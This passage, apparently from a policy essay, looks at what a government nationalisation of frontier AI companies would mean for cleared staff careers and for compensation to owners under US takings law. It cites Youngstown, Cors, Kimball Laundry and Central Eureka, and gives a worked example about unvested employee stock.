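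The company could set up a cleared promotion committee with at least one member who also knows the commercial standards. It could also guarantee that cleared staff receive the same average award as commercial staff in the same grade. That is cheaper than paying everyone a secrecy bonus, and it would not reveal how well the secret project was going.

Ines would find it harder to prove her ability to another employer. AI researchers build reputations by publishing papers and releasing models, and she could do neither without permission. The nuclear weapons laboratories have long held classified conferences where scientists can earn the respect of their peers, but those would not help an AI company much in recruiting her. She might reasonably ask for a fixed term of two or three years and a written right to return to commercial research at the same grade.

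The right to return is worth more to Ines if she works for the same company throughout. If the government later made the subsidiary a non-profit, as it did when it replaced TRW's missile advisers with the Aerospace Corporation, she would stop earning stock in the parent unless somebody negotiated an exception.

### What the government would owe the owners

The government could also take over an AI company outright. The Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. Even with that authority, the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay just compensation, which normally means the market value of what it takes.

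Taking over Anthropic at its listing price would cost the government about $1.5 trillion, more than the roughly $1 trillion the United States budgeted for defence in 2026. Taking over OpenAI as well could add $852 billion. These prices support Harris and Harris's view that the government could not fund a national project alone, although it might pay in bonds or take only part of each company.

The owners might receive less than the market price. The government requisitioned a tugboat during the Second World War, and in *United States v. Cors* (1949) the Supreme Court held that the government did not have to pay the part of the price that came from its own urgent need for boats. By the same reasoning, the government could try to exclude any rise in AI shares that came from investors expecting it to spend heavily on AI. Shareholders would argue that most of the value came from private customers.

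Courts recognise the value of a working business. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Army took over a laundry in Omaha for several years, and the company lost its customers. The Supreme Court ruled that the owners could claim compensation for this loss as well as for the use of the building. An AI company could make a similar claim if the government took over its computers and staff for three years and its customers went elsewhere.

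An AI company might receive no compensation if the government only stopped it from selling its model. During the Second World War, the government ordered gold mines to close, partly so that their miners would move to more essential mines. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court ruled that the government had not taken the mines and owed their owners no compensation. An order to stop selling a frontier model to free researchers and chips for a national project looks rather similar. The company could argue that a ban on selling its main product destroyed almost all the value of its property, but it might lose.

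Employees with unvested stock would be in the weakest position. Suppose Jon has 100,000 vested shares and 100,000 unvested RSUs, and the government buys the company for $60 a share when the market price is $83. Jon receives $6 million for his vested shares and can join a lawsuit for the other $2.3 million. His RSUs were worth $8.3 million at the market price, but he has not earned them yet, and a court might decide that they are not property the government has to pay for.

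Congress could prevent this by converting each unvested share into a right to $60 in cash and keeping the original vesting dates. Jon would then receive another $6 million if he stayed. The government would need to do something like this for its own sake, because otherwise it could spend more than a trillion dollars on an AI company and give the researchers a good reason to leave immediately.
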